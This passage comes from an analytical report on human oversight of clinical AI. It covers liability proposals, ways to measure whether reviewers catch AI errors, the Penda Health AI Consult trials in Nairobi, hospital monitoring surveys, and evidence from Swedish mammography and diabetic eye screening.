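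The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2024), which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, published guidance that emphasises human accountability. JD Supra quotes its position that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI", though how far a board should hold a physician accountable depends on the context and the risk. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the FSMB released the proceedings of a joint forum on 12 November, which list modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as priorities, according to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026).

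Their positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because compensation and professional discipline are separate. A developer could pay for the harm its software caused while a board disciplined the doctor who approved the output without reading it. This would pass both parts of the test if the board considered how much time and information the doctor had. A board that punished doctors for errors they could not realistically have caught would recreate the liability sink, with doctors risking their licences instead of their money.

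In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society called on the UK government to treat AI tools as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The society argues that doctors have little control over how these systems reach their conclusions, and points to the European reforms as a model. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026) describes two of the society's examples, an AI that misses a lung tumour on a chest X-ray and one that recommends too high a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The health department said it would review the recommendations.

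Treating software as a product would put more of the cost of faults on the developer without relieving doctors of their duty of care. A doctor who prescribed an obviously dangerous dose could be negligent, so doctors would still have a reason to check. But the reform would help fewer patients than the examples suggest. A tool that finds 90% of tumours misses one in ten even when it performs as promised, and a court might not call that a defect. The 1987 Act also lets a producer argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A claim against the producer expires ten years after it supplied the product, which could exclude harm that takes a long time to appear.

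Phillips defends negligence law's flexibility, which is valuable when the hospital's staffing contributed to the harm as much as the software did. But under negligence law, the patient must prove that somebody was careless.

The AMA and the Medical Protection Society both represent doctors, and the society also pays for its members' legal defence, so they have an obvious interest in moving costs to developers and hospitals. Their argument about control is still sound for hidden software faults, but it is weaker for errors that a doctor with enough time should have seen.

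### How hospitals and developers respond

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, according to Bettelheim, because the systems' "black box" nature makes flaws hard to identify. This is a good argument about the model itself but a poor one about staffing, because a hospital can see that its reviewers are signing a film every 20 seconds without understanding a neural network. Developers also cannot monitor performance on a hospital's patients unless the hospital shares the results.

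AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. A developer could hold this regulatory position and still accept liability for its errors. Lighter monitoring of low-risk tools is sensible, but if developers also escaped liability through their contracts, they would have less reason to look for faults after the sale.

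The proposed Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would go much further in the developers' favour. It would protect developers from civil liability for their AI's errors when professionals such as doctors use it to serve clients or patients. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model's design, performance, intended uses and known limitations, and keep it current. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or engaged in deliberate misconduct.

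The case for the bill is that a doctor knows the patient and can decide how to use a tool whose limits are public. Predictable liability could also encourage investment. Mello makes the related point in Stanford HAI's article that uncertainty about legal risk raises the cost of capital and affects which products reach patients. But this supports clear rules, which an indemnity or a fixed insurance requirement could provide without immunity.

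The bill fails the first part of the test. A developer that disclosed that its tool misses one in ten small tumours could leave the hospital and the radiologist to pay for those misses, even if a modest investment would halve them. The radiologist would have a strong legal reason to check for missed tumours, but the disclosure would not give them more time to do so. Mello and Guha recommend requiring developers to disclose how they trained their models, without offering a liability shield in exchange.

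### Enterprise liability and no-fault compensation

Under enterprise liability, the hospital or health system is liable for negligence in the care it provides, and patients cannot sue individual clinicians. This suits AI oversight because the hospital buys the tool, sets the caseload and decides how many reviewers to employ. In the $1 million claim above, the hospital could no longer leave an independent radiologist to pay for a review that the hospital had made impossible. It would also have a stronger reason to demand a fair indemnity from the vendor.

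US federal hospitals already have something close to enterprise liability. When a doctor employed by the Department of Veterans Affairs is negligent at work, the patient sues the United States, not the doctor. The NHS comes close in practice, since trusts and their state indemnity pay for employees' negligence. These examples suggest that enterprise liability is workable, but they do not show how it affects the checking of AI outputs.

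Clinicians who cannot be sued may check less. Their licence, professional pride and the employer's audits would still give them reasons to be careful, and a hospital that bore all the losses would want those audits to work. It might also want more control over clinical decisions. The Clinton administration considered enterprise liability in 1993 but retreated after objections, including doctors' fears for their independence. With AI, a liable hospital might order clinicians to follow the software, so enterprise liability should come with a written right for clinicians to override it.

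No-fault compensation pays injured patients without requiring proof of negligence. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation covers treatment injuries this way, and patients generally give up the right to sue for compensation in return. Such a scheme would help someone injured by an AI error that nobody can explain. The patient would still have to show that the treatment or missed diagnosis caused an injury, but would not have to find a defect in the code. Clinicians might also report mistakes more openly if a report could not lead to a lawsuit for damages.

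The weakness of a shared fund is that the party that causes an injury may bear little of its cost. If 100 hospitals of equal size paid equal levies, a hospital that prevented a $500,000 injury by hiring another reviewer would save only $5,000 in levies. A no-fault fund would therefore need to charge unsafe hospitals more and recover money from developers whose tools failed. Otherwise, it would compensate patients reliably but give hospitals and developers almost no financial reason to improve the review.

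## Measuring whether the oversight works

Insurers and employers can reward careful review only if they can distinguish it from a quick signature. Oversight is effective when reviewers detect and correct harmful AI errors in practice, but most of the figures hospitals already collect measure this poorly.

### Override rates, accuracy and review times

Hospitals can usually get the override rate from their record system, but a low rate can mean either that the AI is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, ten of which are wrong, and four reviewers each go through all of them:

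| Reviewer | Override rate | AI errors caught | Final decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 of 10 | 99.0% |
| Catches half the errors | 0.5% | 5 of 10 | 99.5% |
| Catches every error and changes nothing else | 1.0% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Catches every error but also changes 20 correct outputs | 3.0% | 10 of 10 | 98.0% |

The reviewer who accepts everything is right 99% of the time without looking at the cases, while the reviewer in the last row catches every error but scores lower. Accuracy on ordinary cases therefore depends mostly on how good the AI is, and is a poor measure of whether a reviewer would catch a rare error. To decide which reviewer is safer, a hospital has to weigh the harm from ten missed errors against the harm from 20 needless changes.

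A small random audit has the same weakness. A sample of 200 outputs would contain two AI errors on average and would have a 13% chance of containing none.

Researchers seldom publish override rates. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found only four that reported them, with rates from 12% to 38%. Nobody can say whether 12% or 38% is better without knowing how many of those overrides were correct.

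Very short review times are a warning sign, but review time doesn't always show whether a review was adequate. An experienced clinician may need only a few seconds to dismiss an obvious false alarm, and a ten-minute check may include eight minutes on the phone.

Harm discovered later is the measure closest to what matters, but it is rare and slow to appear. If an AI clears 10,000 X-rays and the hospital later learns of no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about three in 10,000, even if follow-up catches every case. A missed cancer may not show up until the following year, and by then the developer may have updated the tool.

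Department-wide averages can also hide a bad shift. A hospital should compare oversight during the day with oversight at night, and quiet hours with busy ones. But comparisons based on ordinary cases are unreliable, because patients who arrive at night may be sicker and the AI may make more mistakes on them.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

With seeded errors, the hospital knows how many mistakes there were to catch, and can put the same kinds of mistake on every shift. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40, or 75%. Let p be the share caught, n the number of seeded errors, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Wilson's formula gives the range of catch rates that fit the result:

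$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here the interval is 0.728 ± 0.130, or about 60% to 86%. If the AI makes 100 similar errors a year, reviewers would miss about 14 to 40 of them. With 400 seeded errors and the same 75% catch rate, the interval narrows to between 70% and 79%.

The formula treats every seeded error as an independent test. The true uncertainty is larger if one reviewer handled most of them or if all 40 were variations on the same mistake.

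Forty errors are also too few for comparing shifts. If reviewers catch 17 of 20 by day and 13 of 20 at night, two equally good shifts would show a gap at least that large by chance more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between catch rates of 85% and 65%, the hospital would need about 73 seeded errors on each shift. Individual scores are even less reliable. If ten reviewers get four errors each, one who normally catches 75% will miss at least two about a quarter of the time.

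The result depends heavily on which errors the hospital plants. Reviewers may catch every invented diagnosis and still overlook a missing warning, so the mix should resemble the mistakes the tool makes. The errors should also be rare, because frequent ones make reviewers more alert. A rate of one in 100 is more realistic than one in five, though it makes the test slower.

Reviewers should know that the hospital runs these tests, but not which cases are tests. The software has to hold back a seeded output once the reviewer signs it, so that no one acts on it. The hospital should also count how often reviewers change correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 40 seeded errors.

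Clinicians can do a cheaper check on AI scribes themselves. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that they write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's, which is roughly one a day for a doctor with 25 daily consultations. Comparing the two can reveal omissions that are easy to overlook when the AI's note is already on the screen.

Hospitals still have to decide what result should make them act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists this as an open question, along with how to measure over-reliance. Setting a threshold before the test helps. If the hospital wanted a catch rate of at least 80%, catching 30 out of 40 errors (75%) would neither meet the standard nor clearly fail it, and it would be sensible to test again with more errors.

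### The Penda Health study in Nairobi

Some of the best evidence on how managers can change clinicians' responses to AI comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's work by reading their notes during the visit. A green tick means the AI has no concerns, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but may leave the plan unchanged. The clinician has to judge whether the AI's advice and warnings are right.

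*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each clinic, and the study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. (The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.) For the clinicians without access, the software ran in "shadow mode", assessing their notes and recording its warnings without showing them, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

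A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the AI. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of all four kinds:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began | Visits per error avoided, after coaching began |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 18 |
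| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 14 |

The treatment figures imply that after coaching began, the raters found an error in about 57% of visits without the AI and still found one in about 49% of visits with it. Errors were hard to judge consistently, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained one.

In the first month, clinicians had training but no systematic follow-up. They initially left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who could not see the warnings. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and began actively managing how clinicians used the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained its strengths and limits and gave weekly coaching. Managers tracked how often each clinician left a warning unresolved, told them how they ranked against their peers, and publicly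 recognised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the warnings.

Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so a better model does not explain the fall. A hospital that buys the same AI but doesn't help its clinicians use it could see much less benefit.

But the study cannot isolate the effect of coaching, because Penda also improved the software. The tool had become slow when many clinicians used it at once, so engineers cut its average response time to under three seconds. They also adjusted the model's instructions to reduce needless alerts. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, too late for a warning to help, so managers asked them to write during the visit. Treatment errors fell further after coaching began, but the difference between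 the two periods could be due to chance (p is about 0.07, calculated from the published confidence intervals).

The share of unresolved warnings is also a flawed target, because the AI can be wrong. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits when the final warning on treatment was red, but still in 34% when it was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so a manager who pressed clinicians to clear every red warning about tests might have gained nothing.

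Clinicians can also clear a warning by rewording the note until the AI accepts it. Korom and colleagues found that treatment errors were reduced by about 20% when AI models rated the visits, compared with 13% when physicians did. They acknowledge that the difference may arise because clinicians had learned to write notes that pass an AI's checks. A hospital that copies Penda's feedback should therefore also include some deliberately wrong warnings, to check that clinicians are not simply learning to obey.

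The improvement came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Over 20 visits, the extra 3.4 minutes add up to more than an hour, which the staffing plan should account for.

OpenAI had a stake in the result. It funded the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and writing. Random assignment and raters who did not know which group they were judging offer some protection against bias, but an independent trial would offer more.

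### The follow-up trial on patient outcomes

The first study did not show that patients in the AI group recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and counted treatment failures within 14 days. These included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and adverse events such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group.

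After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the AI.

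The study was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A single clinic therefore cannot judge its oversight from patient outcomes alone and has to rely on measures closer to the decision.

On those measures, the tool did better. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the AI. The panel also rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

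Clinicians followed the advice in those alerts fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Since clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed it at least partly. A hospital that counted only outright rejections would have missed most of the unjustified responses.

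The trial introduced no extra incentives to use the tool. It can't show whether this explains the disappointing result, because no group received Penda's coaching for comparison. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the AI, which would make the groups more alike. Visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the first study's estimate of extra time may not hold elsewhere.

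The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Agweyu and colleagues report that OpenAI had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why incident reports undercount AI errors

Staff filed only 12 patient safety reports during the ten weeks of the first Penda study, about one for every 3,300 visits. Yet the physician raters found errors in a large share of the visits they examined. Many of those errors will have done no harm, so the two counts should differ. But a hospital with few reports should not conclude that the AI or its reviewers rarely make mistakes.

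A review of patient records shows how much more a deliberate search can find. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of AI Consult. They found actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, though, the tool fully removed a risk that was in the clinician's first draft.

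Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 visits with that version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of visits had contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 100 would be well under one in 1,000. Either the tool's advice changed between the two reviews or the reviewers defined harm differently. A hospital should therefore write down its definition of harm before an audit and have someone outside the project apply it.

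An AI error becomes an incident report only if someone notices the harm, suspects the AI and is willing to report it. The hospital that used the AI may never learn of a complication if the patient goes to another hospital for treatment. As with legal claims, the record may show only an ordinary missed diagnosis. The person best placed to report the mistake is often the one who signed off on it, and may fear blame.

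A report of a serious incident may not show what went wrong. One of Penda's reports concerned an infant who arrived with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, and later died. The AI had produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but the investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. This happened early in the rollout, when alerts were not reliably visible and the software did not record whether clinicians acknowledged them. A useful log has to record what the AI produced, what appeared on the screen and how the clinician responded.

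Someone also has to be responsible for investigating incidents. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) argues that hospitals and other organisations do not always clearly assign responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI, and proposes a framework that covers incident investigation and redress for patients. Incident reports still help uncover kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. They are a poor basis for trends, because a rise in reports after staff training may only mean that staff notice more errors.

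### How many hospitals monitor their AI

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI do some testing, but the surveys mainly cover the model rather than its human oversight. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Local testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to health systems or had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

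Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 tested accuracy, 74% tested for bias and 79% monitored models after launch. These figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. From 2023 to 2024, the share that tested all or most of them rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The 2023 shares are close to Nong's, so testing has probably improved by nearer to ten percentage points than the 20 or 30 that the 82% and 74% would suggest.

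Only 58% of the hospitals monitored all or most of their models after launch. Another 18% did not know whether they monitored any, even though the respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. About half of the surveyed hospitals responded in 2024, and those with little to report may have been less likely to take part.

Hospitals can also mean different things by testing. *TechTarget's AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed outside vendors' tools, 92% said they had evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow functions, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time. Most measured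 a tool's value by efficiency and productivity.

None of these figures measures whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) separates a tool's technical performance from the quality of the decisions people make with it, and the hospital surveys mostly cover technical performance. A hospital could test its model every month without finding out that its reviewers sign off on every output.

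There is little evidence on the oversight itself. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a 2026 review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil does not say who wrote the review or which journal published it. The conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" at launch also goes too far, because the researchers may not have described everything the hospitals did, and 12 studies are a small sample. If one deployment in ten had such a mechanism, a random sample of 12 would include none about 28% of the time.

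Hospitals need to keep monitoring AI models after launch, even if they tested them beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's performance can change without anyone altering it, because patients, equipment and clinical practice change. Hospitals also rarely have trials of patient outcomes to rely on. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that of the 1,357 AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025, researchers found only three that anyone had evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission.

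Australia's medical products regulator found in a year-long review that suppliers were not adequately monitoring some AI scribes, and it plans compliance action against some suppliers, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

### What monitoring costs, and who can afford it

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued joint guidance on using AI in medical care. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, the law professor I. Glenn Cohen explains that under the guidance, hospitals should keep testing and monitoring their AI tools, more often where the risk to patients is higher. They would need committees from several disciplines to track accuracy, errors, adverse events and bias. Hospitals should also tell patients,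 where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care.

By early 2026, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance a condition of accreditation. If it did, hospitals would have a strong reason to comply. Cohen says that in almost every state they need accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes.

Cohen considers the recommendations good but probably infeasible for many hospitals. People at major hospital systems have told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its introduction can cost $300,000 to $500,000. If vetting costs $400,000 and the tool is used for five years, a small hospital with 10,000 relevant cases a year pays $8 a case, while a large system with 500,000 pays 16 cents. The small hospital would also have to pay for continued monitoring.

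Small hospitals already use less AI. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones, according to Chang and colleagues. Strict monitoring rules could widen that gap and keep useful tools from patients whose local hospital has few specialists. But exempting small hospitals would leave their patients less protected from the same errors.

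It would help if hospitals shared the work of evaluating AI tools. Cohen calls it a waste for them to repeat the same evaluation without sharing what they learn. The Biden administration proposed "assurance labs", private organisations that would vet algorithms to agreed standards, but the Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes the approach. Even a good central laboratory could do only part of the evaluation, because a tool's results also depend on each hospital's staffing, training and experience.

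The part a hospital must do locally also costs much less. If each of 40 seeded errors takes half an hour to prepare and ten minutes to review, the test uses about 27 hours of staff time, not counting software setup. Small hospitals with the same tool could share a set of seeded errors and combine their results to get narrower intervals. They can also concentrate on their riskiest tools, in line with the risk-proportionate approach that Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) recommend in an American Heart Association advisory.

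### A study to isolate the effect of staffing

None of this evidence shows how much adding staff would improve the checking of AI outputs. Kaiser and Penda each changed several things at once, and the main experiment on time pressure used a countdown. A direct test would keep the AI, pay and targets the same and change only the number of reviewers.

In the staffing example, nine reviewers are busy 93% of the time and 11 are busy 76%. Researchers could randomly assign either nine or 11 reviewers to each shift in a department. The same people would work at both staffing levels, so differences in skill would largely cancel out. The lower level should be the department's normal staffing, so that the study doesn't put patients at extra risk.

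The main outcome would be the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 85%, the researchers would need about 250 errors at each of the two staffing levels. Because results from the same reviewer tend to be similar, they should add perhaps half, the allowance Agweyu and colleagues made in their trial, which brings the number to 375. If one output in 100 contains a seeded error, an eight-hour shift with 400 outputs would contain four. The study would then need about 94 shifts at each staffing level, or a total of about 19 shifts in each of ten departments.

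The people who judge the overrides need not know how many reviewers were on duty, although the reviewers themselves would. The researchers should also record needless overrides, how long each check takes and how long patients wait. If the 11 reviewers caught no more errors but cleared the queue sooner, the extra staff would have improved the service but not the oversight.

A larger version could also test coaching by giving half of the departments feedback like Penda's. This would show whether feedback helps reviewers who are short of time or only those who have enough. The comparison would need many more than ten departments, because two groups of five could differ for reasons unrelated to coaching.

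## Deciding what to do when the conditions cannot be met

A clinic may find, through a time budget or a test with seeded errors, that it cannot check an AI's output properly. It can address some of the causes by dropping a throughput target, protecting clinicians who override the AI, or renegotiating a contract. But it may have no money for another clinician, and a rural clinic may advertise for a specialist for years without finding one. Whether a clinic in this position should still use the AI depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm its mistakes do, and what happens to patients without it.

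### What an understaffed clinic can do

Not deploying the AI is the simplest choice, and a good one when the tool adds little. A clinic that turns down AI-drafted messages spends perhaps 20 seconds more on each reply and avoids errors that nobody has time to catch. Refusing does patients more harm when the AI offers something they cannot otherwise get. If the nearest eye specialist has a year-long waiting list, some people with diabetes may lose their sight while they wait. The clinic should therefore compare the AI with the care its patients actually receive, which may be none.

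A clinic can also restrict the AI to tasks where mistakes do little harm, but it is hard to judge the risk from the task alone. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the drugs that Doctronic's AI may renew, from cetirizine, an allergy tablet, to apixaban, a blood thinner. Even ibuprofen, also listed, can be dangerous for someone who has failing kidneys or takes apixaban. The limits therefore have to cover patients as well as drugs. They also have to remain adequate after the vendor updates the tool. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool significantly after adoption without the same scrutiny.

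Reviewing only selected cases lets a clinic spend enough time on each. Suppose a clinic has 200 minutes a day to review 100 outputs, and its reviewers catch a third of the errors at two minutes per output and 80% at ten minutes. If the AI marks 20 outputs as uncertain, reviewers can spend ten minutes on each. When those 20 contain 70% of all errors, the clinic catches 56% overall. When they contain less than about 42%, it would do better to spread its time evenly. The clinic can find out what share they contain only by also checking a random sample of the unmarked outputs.

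Sharing a remote team suits clinics that each need only part of a reviewer's time. Four clinics that each need eight hours of review a week can share one full-time post and keep a fifth of the hours spare. But local staff may distrust remote reviewers, as some of Duke's doctors did. A shared team also does little about a shortage of specialists that affects the whole region. The contract should specify how long the team will spend on each case, or the clinics may only be paying to have cases signed off faster.

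The remaining option is to let the system act without case-by-case review, while clinicians handle the exceptions and audit a sample. This needs the fewest staff and works at night. But errors reach patients before anyone can stop them, and a small random audit can easily miss the rare ones.

### Price's argument for tools that work without constant oversight

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks regulators should prepare for that last option. Price's *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) describes three levels of governance: national bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the hospital, and the clinician. Much of the burden falls on the clinician. Most clinicians lack the time or expertise to carry it, and time pressure is worst in poorly funded settings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical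 AI*.

The check is therefore least dependable where patients have the most to gain from AI. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price gives the example of a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to confirm its answers, so a town without one gains nothing from it.

Regulators can make the problem worse by assuming that an attentive expert will be present. Under 2022 FDA guidance discussed in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (Price, 2024), software that only informs clinicians can escape regulation as a medical device if it gives them enough information to evaluate its recommendations themselves. If they are too busy to do so, neither the regulator nor the clinician has checked the tool.

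Price wants developers to test some systems with minimal clinician oversight, for use where there is little medical expertise. This is a harder test, since good results in an ordinary trial may be partly due to experts who corrected the tool's mistakes. After approval, experts would audit random samples. Price would still keep clinicians in the loop in some settings, where hospitals should give them a specific job, such as verifying a result or explaining it kindly to the patient, and the support to do it.

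### Whether a nominal check is better than none

The main objection to Price's proposal is that a tool that works well in one place may not work in another. Price gives the example of an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's environment. A poor clinic is likely to differ from the places where developers test, and it has the fewest people to notice when the tool fails. The proposal can overcome this objection only if the tests include such clinics.

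Audits may not make up for the missing review either. Price acknowledges in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed and that hospitals have no obvious way to share the ones they find. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares the person who monitors an autonomous system to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a student turns up at the office.

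Accountability is also less clear, because a patient harmed by an unreviewed output cannot argue that a clinician reviewed it carelessly and may have to prove a defect in the software instead. Another risk is two standards of care, in which wealthy patients get the AI and a specialist while poor patients get the AI alone. Once a clinic manages without a specialist, its funders may see less reason to pay for one. *Who's really in the loop?*, which deals partly with clinicians in poorer countries with very large patient loads, proposes that communities should have the authority to suspend harmful systems and that liability should move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the systems.

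A nominal check may protect poor patients no better than having no check. If a clinician signs an output after 20 seconds, a poor patient gets the same paperwork as a wealthy patient but less protection. The signature can also do harm if a regulator accepts a weaker test of the software because of it.

This reply is persuasive about reviewers who sign without looking, but less so about reviewers who look hurriedly. The doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues still caught a third of the faulty drafts. Suppose an AI makes nine harmful errors in 1,000 outputs, and one-minute checks catch three of them. The clinic spends nearly 17 hours on the checks, or between five and six hours for each error caught. That time is worth spending to prevent a fatal dose, but not to correct a prescription for the wrong acne cream. Dropping even a poor check is therefore easiest to justify when mistakes do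 little harm, or when the clinic can use the time to prevent more harm elsewhere.

### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence for reducing review comes from the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

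*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. That is 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction of 44.2%.

Radiologists found more cancers with the AI, but that alone doesn't show that the screening was safer, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

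| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers is therefore too strong. The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and narrowly succeeded. The improvement in the share of cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

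A department short of radiologists could therefore give up nearly half its readings without finding fewer cancers. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists also did well with AI, finding 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. Denmark's national programme cut its readers' workload by a third while finding more cancers. But neither comparison was randomised, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

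MASAI does not support removing the radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing that. The AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). But radiologists also read every mammogram in that trial, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

### Eye screening without a specialist

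Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, has gone further. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the eye in a primary care office and reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the images first. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after Abràmoff and colleagues tested it at ten American primary care sites. It detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

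If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system would refer 87 of them, along with 81 who do not have it. A specialist would see 168 patients instead of 1,000, and 13 patients with the disease would be wrongly told they do not have it. Thirteen is a lot if those patients would otherwise have seen a specialist, but not if most of the 1,000 would have gone unscreened. The trial took place in the kind of clinic that would use the tool, and the result did not depend on an expert correcting the tool, which is roughly what Price asks for.

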